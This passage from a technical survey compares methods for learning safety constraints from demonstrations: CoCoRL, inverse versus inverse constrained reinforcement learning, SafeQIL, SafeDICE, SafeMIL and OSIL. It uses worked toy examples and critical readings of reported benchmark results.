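When the budget is above zero, the assumption of safe demonstrations is stricter than it looks, because it applies to a demonstrator's average behaviour, not to each recording. Each recording of the half-and-half expert shows a trip with a cost of either 1 or 0, so a learner that treated each recording as a separate demonstrator would put "always S" in the hull. To estimate the average, the learner needs many recordings from the same person, and halving the permitted error takes four times as many. Lindner and colleagues say that when only a few recordings are available, a guarantee needs a further assumption, such as that every trajectory is safe.

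The choice of features matters just as much. If a single feature counts crossings of either hazard, a policy that takes R on half of its trips falls inside the hull, which runs from 0 to 0.5. If separate features count the two hazards, every policy that uses R falls outside the hull, because no demonstration used R. The safety proof no longer applies if the true cost depends on something the features omit.

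### Tests on grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on grids of 10 by 10 cells. Each grid had 20 goal cells and 10 "limited" cells, and four constraints with randomly drawn budgets restricted how often the agent could visit the limited ones. They compared CoCoRL with three kinds of IRL:

- one that infers a reward for each expert and averages them;
- one that infers a separate reward for each expert plus a penalty that all of them share;
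- one that receives the experts' true rewards and infers only the shared penalty.

Each of these methods adds what it has learned to the new task's reward. A fourth competing method, an idealised form of imitation, keeps the experts' exact policies and uses whichever scores best on the new task.

Over 100 random grids, CoCoRL always returned safe policies and approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. Lindner and colleagues report that none of the IRL methods learned safe policies, not even the one with the true rewards. Their appendix reports slightly better results for tasks like those in training, where the two methods without the true rewards were unsafe at first and later safe, but performed the task poorly once safe.

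Idealised imitation matched CoCoRL exactly on the original tasks and on grids with new goals. With linear rewards, the best point in the convex hull of the demonstrations is always one of the demonstrations, so choosing among the demonstrators' policies works as well as CoCoRL. CoCoRL had an advantage only when the environment's dynamics changed. In that test, a random action replaced one in five of the agent's actions during training and none afterwards. The copied policies became unsafe, but CoCoRL could look for new policies with safe feature expectations.

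The second set of tests used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. Simulated drivers had different destinations and preferences about speed and heading, but obeyed the same four limits: speeding in at most 20% of steps, driving too close to another car in at most 20%, leaving the road in at most 10% and colliding in at most 5%. "Safe" in these results means within those limits. The learner had to handle more drivers like those in training, a new task (going straight after seeing only left and right turns), and aggressive traffic after demonstrations among defensive drivers.

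Over five runs per setting, CoCoRL stayed within the limits every time, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high returns. Part of this safety record came from a default controller that stands still before the intersection and earns a return of 0. The agent used it when the optimiser failed to find any policy inside the hull, which sometimes happened when the hull was small. Lindner and colleagues checked that every policy the optimiser did find in the hull was truly safe.

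The agents trained by IRL usually avoided crashes (crashing also lowered their reward), but they broke the speed limit and drove too close to other cars. Both violations were much more frequent on the new task, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size.

The driving test was also made easier for CoCoRL. For simplicity, Lindner and colleagues restricted its features to four indicators, for speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road, and the true constraints were limits on exactly these. CoCoRL was therefore given the kinds of event that were dangerous and had to learn only how much of each the drivers tolerated. The researchers say that the method also works with all nine features, given more numerous and more varied demonstrations.

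### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the simpler approach. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) has three nested parts: it searches for a cost function c, a multiplier λ and a policy π. Following Kim and colleagues, they write the problem as a game in which the learner chooses c and λ to maximise, and π to minimise,

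J(expert, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

Here J is the expected return of a policy under the given reward. The expression measures how much better the expert does than the learner once the penalty is in place.

The game contains c and λ only as the product λc, so a cost of 1 on S with a multiplier of 4 is the same as a cost of 4 with a multiplier of 1. Hugessen and colleagues therefore prove that the learner can drop λ whenever the class of allowed cost functions is closed under scaling, meaning that it contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. Maximising over c alone cannot give a higher value than maximising over both, because λ = 1 is always available, and it cannot give a lower value, because every λc is already an allowed cost. They also show that if rewards and costs are linear functions of the same fixed features, any solution of the corresponding IRL problem solves the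 ICRL problem.

The classifier of Anwar and colleagues does not meet the condition, because its output stays between 0 and 1 and doubling a cost of 0.7 gives 1.4, which is outside that range. Hugessen and colleagues replace it with a network whose output has no fixed upper limit. Their basic version then clips the costs to between 0 and 20. This technically breaks the condition again, but rescaling the rewards should keep the costs the method needs within that range.

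They tested three further changes. The first replaces the clipping with a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's own steps, which pushes the cost towards zero where the expert goes and lets it grow elsewhere. The second uses separate value estimates for reward and cost, because the learned cost keeps changing during training while the reward stays the same. The third periodically resets the final layer of a network, because networks trained early on one goal can be slow to adapt when the goal changes.

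Hugessen and colleagues tested the methods on the five simulated robots in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with five runs per method. They measured how often a run broke the constraint and how much reward the robot collected before its first violation, then compared IRL with maximum-entropy ICRL on four summary statistics for each measure. Basic IRL broke the constraint less often than ICRL, by a statistically significant margin on three of the four statistics. With all the changes, IRL again had significantly fewer violations on three, and it also collected significantly more reward on all four. The penalty on the squared cost accounted for most of the improvement over basic IRL. Separate value estimates and resets helped slightly when combined but not on their own.

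Hugessen and colleagues also repeated the benchmark's test with imperfect experts on Half-Cheetah, where a simple IRL method had performed poorly. The improved IRL method and the ICRL method both violated the constraint in almost none of their runs. The improved IRL method collected more reward, but the difference was significant only when 20% of the demonstrations were unsafe, the smallest share tested.

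Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain from IRL may come from the reinforcement learning algorithm, because their IRL agents used soft actor-critic (SAC) while their ICRL agents used PPO. When they tried to run ICRL with SAC, none of six settings worked well on all five robots. Results also varied widely between runs. They conclude that IRL can compete with ICRL, not that it is always better.

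### Moving a learned penalty to a new environment

Every robot in these tests had the same task as its expert. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches on the original task and after the environment changes. They call the learned penalty a reward correction, which is a term added to the known reward to make the expert's policy optimal.

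On the original task, their theory favours the correction. They compare how many samples a learner needs to find all the corrections that fit the expert with how many it needs to find all the cost functions that do. For each sample, the learner may pick any state and action and observe what happens next. For cost functions they use an earlier bound from *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024), which exceeds their bound for corrections by a factor that includes 1/(1 − γ)². This term is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

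A reward correction only has to make the expert's actions look best. To infer a cost, the learner needs extra samples to work out whether each action the expert avoided would have brought more reward, because an optimal expert would pass up a higher-reward action only to avoid its cost. But the factor of 100 compares two upper bounds on the number of samples, and either bound may be loose, so it does not prove that ICRL needs 100 times as much data.

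A reward penalty learned from demonstrations can fail in a new environment. For example, one path might have a reward of 2 but pass through an unsafe state, while another has a reward of 1 and is safe. The expert takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.1 on the unsafe state explains this choice, since it lowers the unsafe path's total to 0.9. If each reward changes by just 0.1 in the new environment, to 2.1 for the unsafe path and 0.9 for the safe one, the same penalty leaves the unsafe path with the higher total, 1.0.

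A hard constraint cannot fail like this, because no amount of reward makes up for entering a forbidden state. Yue and colleagues prove that a cost inferred under a hard constraint keeps the agent away from forbidden actions in the new environment if those actions were tempting in both environments. R tempted nobody in the original task, so the theorem does not cover the hazard there once a wider road makes R attractive.

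The advantage shrinks under a soft constraint. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the learned cost of a dangerous state is 0.6, so the agent can't go straight there on every trip. If the new layout delays the visit by ten steps and γ is 0.9, the discounted cost falls to about 0.21, which is within the budget. According to Yue and colleagues, changes in the environment's dynamics can therefore undermine both a learned cost and a correction, but a change in reward undermines only the correction.

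They tested both methods on four 7-by-7 grids with forbidden cells and a single goal. The goal was worth 1 in the original grids and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones, which were also slightly more random. On the original grids, the reward correction reached good behaviour in fewer rounds. On the new ones, it led agents into forbidden cells, whereas the learned cost led to policies that avoided those cells and earned as much as the expert. The design made this outcome likely because all the reward was at the goal. Multiplying that reward by 7 does not change which safe route is best, but it makes a fixed penalty a seventh as large relative to the reward.

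### How far the results conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears on the expert's own task. The first proposition of Lindner and colleagues depends on a tie between policies, which does not arise when the expert never breaks a hard constraint. If the expert in the three-route example always takes L, any penalty on S above 4 makes "always L" the only best policy. Hugessen and colleagues tested robots with position limits, and the benchmark's standard demonstrations contained no violations, so their experiments provide little evidence about experts who use up a positive budget.

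Rewarding the agent for randomness, as maximum-entropy methods do, can also remove ties under a soft constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with a suitable randomness bonus, a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with a corrected reward. In the example, leaving R aside, a penalty of 4 on S makes the two routes equally good. The bonus then makes the half-and-half mixture optimal, because it is the most random policy. For a budget of 0.3 and a bonus weight of 1, the correct penalty would be about 4.85.

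The bonus does not make one penalty work for two tasks. When the reward for S is 20, the correct penalty for a budget of 0.5 is still 14. Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that the bonus solves this. They say that on a new task, designers should remove the learned function from the reward, use it as a constraint, and let training find a new multiplier. In their grid tests, Lindner and colleagues and Yue and colleagues instead added the old penalty to the new reward unchanged.

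The table shows what the two procedures do in the three-route example when S gives a reward of 10 in the expert's task and 20 in the new one.

| Expert's budget | What the agent carries over | Best policy on the new task | Expected hazard crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a fixed penalty of 5 on S | always S | 1 |
| 0 | a cost on S, with a budget of 0 | always L | 0 |
| 0.5 | a fixed penalty of 4 on S | always S | 1 |
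| 0.5 | a cost of 4 on S, with a budget of 2 | half S, half L | 0.5 |

In the last row, the budget of 2 is the expert's average cost under the learned cost function. The multiplier rises from 1 to 3.5, which raises the effective penalty from 4 to 14. The agent therefore needs the expert's average cost as well as the cost function, and if the expert was more careful than the true budget required, the agent will be too careful as well.

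A function learned as a penalty may not always make a good constraint. A correction only has to make the expert's choices score highest, and a bonus of 5 on L does that as well as a penalty of 5 on S. But the bonus would be useless as a constraint because it puts no cost on S. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by favouring positive costs and pushing them towards zero on the expert's steps. Their experiments show that the function reproduces the expert's behaviour, but they all used the expert's task, so they did not test whether it would keep an agent safe on another task. The function may also prohibit harmless states that the expert never visited, as constraints learned by ICRL often do.

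### When the reward is unknown as well

Hugessen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the expert's reward, as do Yue and colleagues. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the opposite case, in which the learner knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. They find that a constraint can hide information about what the expert wants.

Suppose again that the expert chooses between S and L, with a bonus for randomness weighted at 1. Without a constraint, the frequency of each choice shows how much more the expert values one route than the other. An expert who takes S on 98.2% of trips values it at 4 more than L. With a budget of 0.5, the same expert takes S on half of all trips, and so does one who values S at 14 more. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that learners can recover the reward of an unconstrained expert of this kind up to potential-based shaping, but that this may no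 longer hold under safety constraints. To guarantee that an inferred reward carries over to new constraints and new dynamics, the learner must meet the stricter requirement of recovering it up to a constant.

If the observer knows neither the reward nor the constraints, the expert who takes each route half the time might like both equally and face no constraint. Or the expert might prefer S and have a budget of 0.5, or prefer L but have to use S at least half the time. More recordings of the same expert on the same task would not help the observer tell which explanation is right.

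CoCoRL avoids the problem because it does not infer the reward, and its hull is safe under all three explanations. Lindner and colleagues also show how to identify some policies as certainly unsafe, if the demonstrators are optimal, their rewards are linear in the features, and each of them values at least two of the demonstrated policies differently. For example, the demonstrator who takes S half the time would have earned a higher return by taking it more often, so crossing this hazard on more than half of all trips must break a constraint. Policies between this demonstrator's and always choosing L are safe.

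If the hazard on R has its own feature, any policy that uses R falls into neither group, because the demonstrators' choices provide no evidence about whether it is safe. Lindner and colleagues suggest that such policies could be a starting point for a version of the method that requests more demonstrations.

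## SafeQIL: scoring actions by reward and by closeness to demonstrations

An agent can learn from safe demonstrations without working out which constraints the demonstrators were obeying. Papadopoulos and Vouros take this approach in SafeQIL (Safe Q Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning), published at the AAMAS 2026 conference. The agent observes the task reward but never a cost. SafeQIL estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones and lowers the value of unfamiliar states.

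Papadopoulos and Vouros object to the way ICRL scores whole trajectories. The model of Anwar and colleagues weights a trajectory by exp(return) multiplied by the classifier's output at every step. A single output near 0 therefore brings the whole trajectory's weight close to 0, which can make the agent too cautious. But an output of 0.5, which may only reflect uncertainty, just halves the weight. An extra reward of 0.7 cancels that out, because exp(0.7) is about 2, so the agent may take a doubtful step for a modest gain. The objection about excessive caution applies more to the model that trains the classifier than to the agent, which is penalised separately at each step and can avoid further penalties by returning to permitted states.

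### Mixing the task reward with a safety term

SafeQIL scores each step separately. At each step, the agent learns from the mixed reward

R = I(s) r_d(s, a) + [1 − I(s)] r_s(s).

Here r_d is the task reward, r_s is a safety penalty that is never positive, and I(s) is a score for the state from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The agent receives the task reward when I(s) = 1 and only the penalty r_s when I(s) = 0.

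A discriminator provides both I(s) and r_s. It is a neural network that estimates φ(s), the probability that a state came from the demonstrations and not from the agent's own experience. (This φ has nothing to do with the potential Φ in reward shaping.) SafeQIL uses φ(s) as I(s), and sets

r_s(s) = log φ(s).

The natural logarithm of φ is 0 when φ is 1, −0.69 at 0.5 and −2.3 at 0.1, and it falls without limit as φ approaches 0.

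In the three-route example, suppose that the demonstrators always take L and that the discriminator outputs 0.9 for L and 0.1 for the other routes. Treating each route as a single step gives these scores:

| Route | Return | φ | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 0.1 | −1.07 |
| L | 6 | 0.9 | 5.39 |
| R | 2 | 0.1 | −1.87 |
| R after widening | 13 | 0.1 | −0.77 |

S scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2.30) = −1.07. The agent takes L, and still does after the road on R is widened, even though the demonstrations gave ICRL almost no evidence of the hazard on R. But it would avoid R just as strongly if R were harmless.

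A high enough return can still outweigh the penalty. An unfamiliar route with φ = 0.1 would beat L if its return were above about 75, while one with φ = 0.5 would need a return of about 11.5.

SafeQIL scores actions step by step, so an agent that has strayed from the demonstrated states still gains by returning to them. Suppose it is in a state that counts as fully unsafe, with a penalty of 2.3, and the discount factor is 0.9. An action that leads straight to a demonstrated state worth 6 has a value of −2.3 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.1. An action that leads to another such unsafe state, from which the agent then returns, has a value of −2.3 + 0.9 × 3.1, or about 0.5. The immediate penalty is the same for both actions because log φ(s) depends only on the state, so the difference in value comes from how soon the agent returns.

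### A cap on the value of unfamiliar states

Papadopoulos and Vouros prove a theorem about an idealised version in which I(s) is 1 on the support of the demonstrations and 0 outside it. If task rewards are never negative and the safety term is never positive, an action outside the demonstrations cannot have a higher Q-value than the actions in the closest reachable demonstrated states. The proof compares the two step by step, using the fact that the agent receives at most zero at each step outside the demonstrations and at least zero at each step inside them.

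The restriction to the closest states matters because an unfamiliar state can be worth less than one demonstrated state but more than another. Suppose a demonstration receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, its three steps are worth 8.1, 9 and 10. An unfamiliar state with a penalty of 0.5 that leads to the last step is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5, which is less than the last step but more than the first.

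The proof also assumes that no policy does better from a demonstrated state than the demonstrator does, which may be false if the demonstrator is cautious or clumsy. The requirement that task rewards are never negative can also restrict the result, although Papadopoulos and Vouros say they can assume it without loss of generality. In an ordinary endless task, a designer could add a constant to every reward without changing the best policy. In the mixed reward, however, a constant k adds I(s)k, which is larger in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones, so it can change which policy is best.

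SafeQIL's discriminator gives a probability rather than a yes or no, and Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the inequality may then fail. A yes-or-no test would be of little use in their experiments, because nearly every state would count as outside the demonstrations. Positions and speeds are continuous and the layout can change between episodes, so a robot hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice.

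They therefore build the inequality into training. For each state s that the agent has visited, the algorithm looks up the closest demonstrated state s*, with its recorded action a*. It then calculates a cap:

cap = r_d(s*, a*) + γ × (estimated value of the next demonstrated step).

If the estimated value of the agent's action exceeds the cap, the algorithm adds the squared excess, multiplied by 1 − φ(s), to the training loss.

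This pulls high estimates down without forcing them under the cap. Suppose S has a return of 20, φ is 0.5, and the cap, taken from L, is 6. Without the cap, the value of S would be 10 − 0.35 = 9.65. With it, the estimate settles at the average of 20, −0.69 and 6, which is about 8.4, so S still scores higher than L. As the agent keeps taking S, the discriminator receives more states from S that appear in no demonstration, so φ falls and the agent eventually stops preferring S. At φ = 0.1, the mixed reward for S is −0.07, far below the cap.

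The published lookup formula selects the demonstrated state that minimises cosine similarity to the agent's state. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers, from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions, so minimising it selects the least similar state. The formula is probably a slip, because the paper does not explain this choice and describes the result as the "closest" state. Software that followed the formula literally would take its caps from unrelated parts of the demonstrations. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so even with the sign corrected, velocities of (1, 2) and (2, 4) would count as a perfect match, although one robot is moving twice as fast.

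### How training proceeds

SafeQIL is built on soft actor-critic (SAC), which estimates Q-values and trains a partly random policy that favours actions with high values. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The agent takes one action, and the algorithm stores what happened in a memory.
2. The algorithm draws 256 steps from this memory and 256 from the demonstrations.
3. For each of the agent's states, it looks up a demonstrated state and calculates the cap.
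4. It trains the discriminator to output values near 1 for demonstrated states and near 0 for the agent's. A further term, the gradient penalty, discourages abrupt changes in the output between similar states.
5. It adjusts the Q-values to reduce four errors, described below.
6. It shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values, with a bonus for randomness.

Two of the errors in step 5 measure how far the Q-value is from a target. Target A uses the task reward and has weight φ(s), while target B uses log φ(s) and has weight 1 − φ(s). The Q-value that minimises φ(Q − A)² + (1 − φ)(Q − B)² is φA + (1 − φ)B, so the two errors together reproduce the mixed reward. The third error is the amount by which the Q-value exceeds the cap. The fourth applies the task-reward target to the demonstrated steps at full weight, regardless of the discriminator's output, which helps give demonstrated actions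 high values.

Papadopoulos and Vouros derive this last idea from the probability of the demonstrations. In the kind of policy they use, the probability of an action is exp(Q − V), where V is a total over all the actions in that state. They drop V and aim for high Q-values on the demonstrated steps. But raising the Q-values of all actions in a state equally also raises V, so the demonstrated action becomes more likely only if its Q-value rises relative to the others.

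The discriminator's output, φ, depends on how often the agent visits a state compared with the expert, so it is not a probability of safety. Suppose a region accounts for a share e of the demonstrated steps and a share b of the steps in the agent's memory. A perfect discriminator would output e/(e + b) there. If the agent copied the demonstrators exactly, φ would be 0.5 everywhere, so even safe states would carry a penalty of 0.69. If the agent spent three times the demonstrators' share of its time in a safe region, φ would be 0.25 there. Qadri and colleagues found the same ratio of agent to expert visits in an idealised version of ICRL.

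In the experiments, each agent trained for a million steps, and the memory was large enough to hold them all. The agent learns which states are unfamiliar by visiting them, so SafeQIL, like ICRL, needs a simulator or some other place where mistakes are harmless.

### Results on four tasks

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks: PointGoal1, CarButton1, CarPush2 and PointCircle2, where the only constraints are boundaries. For each task, they recorded 40 demonstrations by a person steering the robot with a keyboard. They trained every method three times, then ran 40 test episodes.

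The paper reports that each recording included the cost. However, the description of the published dataset, *Human-Generated Demonstrations for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, lists the robot's state, camera images, actions and rewards but no cost. Either way, SafeQIL's updates do not use the cost. The demonstrator's recorded cost averaged 0 on every task.

The competing methods include Anwar and colleagues' original ICRL and the variational version by Liu, Luo and colleagues. ICRL appears twice, once with a setting that allows half a million training steps and once with a setting from the variational method that allows three million. Papadopoulos and Vouros also trained SAC-GAIL, an imitation learner based on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Its discriminator is much like SafeQIL's, but it ignores the task reward and uses the logarithm of the discriminator's output as its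 only reward. Each cell in the table gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.27 / 34.22 | 27.06 / 29.28 | −3.81 / 70.11 | −0.62 / 57.20 |
| ICRL, short training | 23.21 / 62.60 | 28.36 / 177.88 | 0.31 / 222.01 | 0.00 / 203.10 |
| ICRL, long training | −0.50 / 42.80 | 8.21 / 34.07 | −15.83 / 145.94 | 1.15 / 178.81 |
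| Variational ICRL | 21.87 / 62.97 | 26.29 / 5.49 | −14.12 / 34.65 | −9.05 / 55.80 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.17 / 44.80 | 11.89 / 33.95 | 0.14 / 98.15 | 0.76 / 87.97 |
| SAC with no constraint | 27.47 / 49.15 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 19.49 / 299.27 | 1.50 / 245.36 |
| Human demonstrator | 11.39 / 0 | 24.28 / 0 | 14.11 / 0 | 7.46 / 0 |

On PointGoal1, SafeQIL had the lowest cost of any learner, 30% below that of unconstrained SAC, but its reward was 81% lower. The human demonstrator earned more than twice SafeQIL's reward at zero cost, so the task does not require giving up that much reward to be safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe SafeQIL as the only method here that improved on SAC's safety and kept a positive reward. SAC-GAIL also did both on average, but its runs varied so much that its cost plus one standard deviation was higher than SAC's.

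SafeQIL's best result was on PointCircle2, where it cut the cost by 92% and earned slightly more reward than the demonstrator. Variational ICRL earned about the same reward with less than a fifth of SafeQIL's cost.

On the two car tasks, SafeQIL reduced the cost by about three quarters, but its average reward was negative. A robot that stood still would make no progress, earn a reward of about 0 and have few chances to hit anything. SafeQIL may therefore have done worse than such a robot on both reward and cost, though Papadopoulos and Vouros did not test one. The other learners also did badly on these tasks. Variational ICRL had lower average costs than SafeQIL on both, but much worse rewards. On CarPush2, even unconstrained SAC earned only a fifth of the human's reward, so the task was too hard for SAC as they trained it, with or without constraints.

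Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces costs compared with ICRL and variational ICRL. Their table supports this for ICRL, but variational ICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, though the difference on CarPush2 was tiny. SafeQIL had a lower average cost than SAC-GAIL on every task, but SAC-GAIL earned more task reward on three of them, even though it never used the task reward in training.

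Papadopoulos and Vouros choose a winner for each task by dividing the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage reduction in reward, both relative to SAC. When the ratio is calculated from average results, SafeQIL comes first only on PointGoal1, with 0.38. The human demonstrator would score 1.71 there by the same calculation. Variational ICRL comes first on PointCircle2 (1.78 against 1.71 for SafeQIL), and SAC-GAIL comes first on CarButton1 (0.68 against 0.64) and CarPush2 (1.30 against 0.54).

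They also calculate a pessimistic version, which adds one standard deviation to each cost and subtracts one from each reward. This puts SafeQIL ahead on CarButton1, 0.39 to 0.34, but with only three runs per method, that lead is weak evidence. SafeQIL's cost there was 70 with a standard deviation of 73, so its runs must have differed greatly.

Papadopoulos and Vouros chose the strength of SafeQIL's gradient penalty separately for each task, and they tuned all the methods to improve the trade-off between reward and true cost. The agents never saw the cost, but the researchers used it to choose the settings. Someone who couldn't observe the cost would have to choose settings another way, and the results might be worse.

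### Removing components and adding demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time on PointGoal1. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 |
| Cap not matched to similar states | 3.74 ± 2.52 | 30.25 ± 19.10 |
| No cap | 4.34 ± 4.41 | 29.02 ± 14.03 |
| Values forced to equal the cap | −10.62 ± 7.81 | 15.47 ± 8.67 |
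| No penalty for unfamiliar states | 1.07 ± 0.91 | 44.99 ± 4.95 |
| No training on demonstrated steps | −3.71 ± 1.00 | 8.41 ± 3.76 |
| No task-reward target for the agent's own steps | 2.67 ± 1.78 | 15.42 ± 13.81 |

Every removal lowered the average reward, and all but one also lowered the average cost. Removing the cap reduced the cost from 34 to 29 but made the runs about five times as variable. Papadopoulos and Vouros infer that the cap makes safety more consistent. This is plausible, and consistency matters when a single bad agent can do damage, but three runs are too few to measure variability well. The experiment provides no evidence that the cap makes the agent safer on average.

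The exception was the penalty, log φ(s). Without it, the average cost rose to 45, close to the 49 of unconstrained SAC, and the reward also fell. The learned penalty therefore seems to contribute more to SafeQIL's safety than the cap does.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tried 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations and found no steady improvement, even though more demonstrations ought to help a method that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, by making more of the safe states familiar. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL did best with 160. Its reward rose to 11.30, about the same as the human's, and its cost stayed at 34. With 320, the reward fell to 6.64 and the cost rose to 44. On CarPush2, the cost was 57 with 40 demonstrations, 58 with 80, 100 with 160 and 77 with 320.

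The SafeQIL paper suggests that the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so the larger datasets contained different actions for very similar states. The cap given by the closest demonstrated state could then differ considerably from one occasion to the next. The paper proposes giving the policy a memory of recent steps so that it can recognise which style the demonstrator was using, but it does not test the explanation or the remedy.

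### How far SafeQIL differs from a reward penalty

Papadopoulos and Vouros contrast their method with reward shaping, which they associate with known costs, and they state that SafeQIL does not approximate the costs. But −log φ(s) is a number that is never negative and that grows as a state becomes less familiar. Writing ĉ(s) for −log φ(s) turns the mixed reward into

R = φ(s) r_d(s, a) − [1 − φ(s)] ĉ(s).

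This is a task reward minus a penalty. Like a collision penalty, the penalty is meant to change the best policy, and it does not have the form of potential-based shaping. SafeQIL learns ĉ from the demonstrations instead of using a hand-written penalty. In that respect it resembles the inverse reinforcement learning that Hugessen and colleagues defend.

ĉ measures distance from the demonstrations rather than estimating the real cost, so the method works only to the extent that unfamiliar states are also dangerous. The discriminator receives states but not rewards, so it cannot infer the hazard on S as ICRL does, from the fact that the expert gave up 4 units of return to avoid it. It treats a state that demonstrators avoided because it was dangerous the same as one they had no reason to visit. If the cost were known, a designer could let the agent use any safe shortcut, even one that no person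 had taken.

Multiplying the task reward by φ(s) is a bigger departure from an ordinary penalty. A fixed penalty of 5 on S stops working when the return on S rises from 10 to 20. With φ = 0.1, SafeQIL counts only a tenth of that return, so S scores −0.07 and L remains the better choice. Scaling up every reward in the task by the same large number does not make S the better choice either, because S keeps a tenth of its return and L keeps nine tenths. This protection depends on the discriminator recognising S as unfamiliar. If φ for S is 0.5 instead, S with a return of 20 beats L even with the cap.

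Papadopoulos and Vouros say SafeQIL is limited by the discriminator's reliability in unfamiliar regions, the coverage and quality of the demonstrations, and the simple lookup of the closest state. They hope to improve the lookup by learning a representation of states that reflects the task.

Neither SafeQIL's main results nor its appendices include an agent that received the true cost, such as one trained with PPO-Lagrangian, so they do not show how much worse SafeQIL performs because it cannot observe that cost. The human's perfect record shows that safe behaviour is possible on all four tasks, but not that a learning algorithm could find it with the same amount of training. In tests by Spoor and colleagues, agents that received the cost could not keep it within a budget of 25 on a Goal task, so the difficulty of the task may explain some of SafeQIL's remaining cost of 34 on PointGoal1.

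## Learning from trajectories marked as undesirable and from generated counterexamples

SafeQIL keeps an agent away from unfamiliar states because safe demonstrations do not show which of those states are dangerous. For the same reason, constraints inferred from safe data alone tend to forbid harmless states that no expert visited. To get evidence of what is dangerous, designers can collect recordings of bad behaviour, ask someone to label what the agent does in training, or use a model of the world to generate higher-reward behaviour that the expert could have chosen but didn't.

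### SafeDICE: subtracting the bad recordings

People can often recognise bad behaviour they could not define. Traffic cameras record drivers running red lights, and users report offensive chatbot replies. Each record marks a whole trajectory as undesirable, which researchers call a non-preferred trajectory, but does not show which steps were at fault.

SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues published in 2023, learns from a small set of marked trajectories and a large set of unmarked ones. It works offline, so the learner has only the recordings and cannot act in the environment. The recordings contain neither rewards nor costs. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, explain that SafeDICE assumes every unmarked trajectory has either a low cost or a high cost, with nothing in between. The unmarked data are then a mixture of good behaviour and behaviour like that in the marked set. If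 a share α of the mixture is bad, the learner can recover the good part by subtraction:

good = (unmarked − α × marked) / (1 − α).

Each term is the frequency of a given state and action. A discriminator trained to tell marked steps from unmarked ones provides the ratio of these frequencies. The learner then imitates the unmarked steps, giving more weight to those that seem to belong to the good part.

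In the three-route example, suppose all the marked travellers took S, while 40% of the unmarked travellers took S and 60% took L. With α at 0.4, the subtraction removes S and leaves only L. Now suppose there is also a route M that crosses half of the hazard on S, and that 40% of unmarked travellers take S, 40% take L and 20% take M. The subtraction still removes S, but a third of the remaining trips use M, so the learner copies trips across half of the hazard as if they were good behaviour. The result also depends on α, since a value of 0.2 in the first case would leave S as a quarter of the supposedly good behaviour.

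### SafeMIL: comparing groups of trajectories

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns a cost for each step from labels on whole trajectories. It adapts multiple-instance learning, in which only groups of items, called bags, have labels. A bag is labelled positive if it contains at least one positive item, but the label doesn't show which items are positive.

Their bags are groups of K trajectories. Every trajectory in a bag from the marked set is bad. If a share g of the unmarked trajectories is good, a bag from the unmarked set contains at least one good trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − g)ᴷ. When one unmarked trajectory in five is good, this is 89% for a bag of 10 and 99% for 20.

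The algorithm adds up the predicted costs of the steps in each trajectory, averages the totals within each bag, and trains the cost function to give marked bags the higher average. Steps equally common in both kinds of bag cancel out, so the predicted cost rises on steps that are more common in marked trajectories. It may also rise on a harmless bend just before the hazard on S, because every marked traveller took that bend.

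The proof that a marked bag has a higher average cost than an unmarked one assumes that all bad trajectories cost about the same. Without this assumption, one good trajectory may not lower the unmarked bag's average enough. For example, if every trajectory in a marked bag costs 5, its average is 5, but an unmarked bag with two trajectories that cost 0 and 20 has an average of 10.

SafeMIL then imitates the unmarked trajectories, weighting each by exp(−predicted cost/β). When β is 1, a trajectory whose predicted cost is 2 higher than another's counts about a seventh as much. Burnwal and colleagues report that, over five training runs per method, SafeMIL's median safety was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's. However, weighting whole trajectories works only if some of the recorded trajectories are safe from start to finish.

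### OSIL: a learned cost with imitation in place of reward

In OSIL, the same three researchers drop the assumption that unmarked trajectories are either good or bad. They compare one marked trajectory with one unmarked trajectory at a time. Let C(N) be the predicted discounted cost of the marked trajectory and C(U) that of the unmarked one. The loss is

−log [ exp C(N) / (exp C(N) + exp C(U)) ],

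which falls as the marked trajectory's predicted cost rises relative to the other's. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with every label stating that the marked trajectory is worse.

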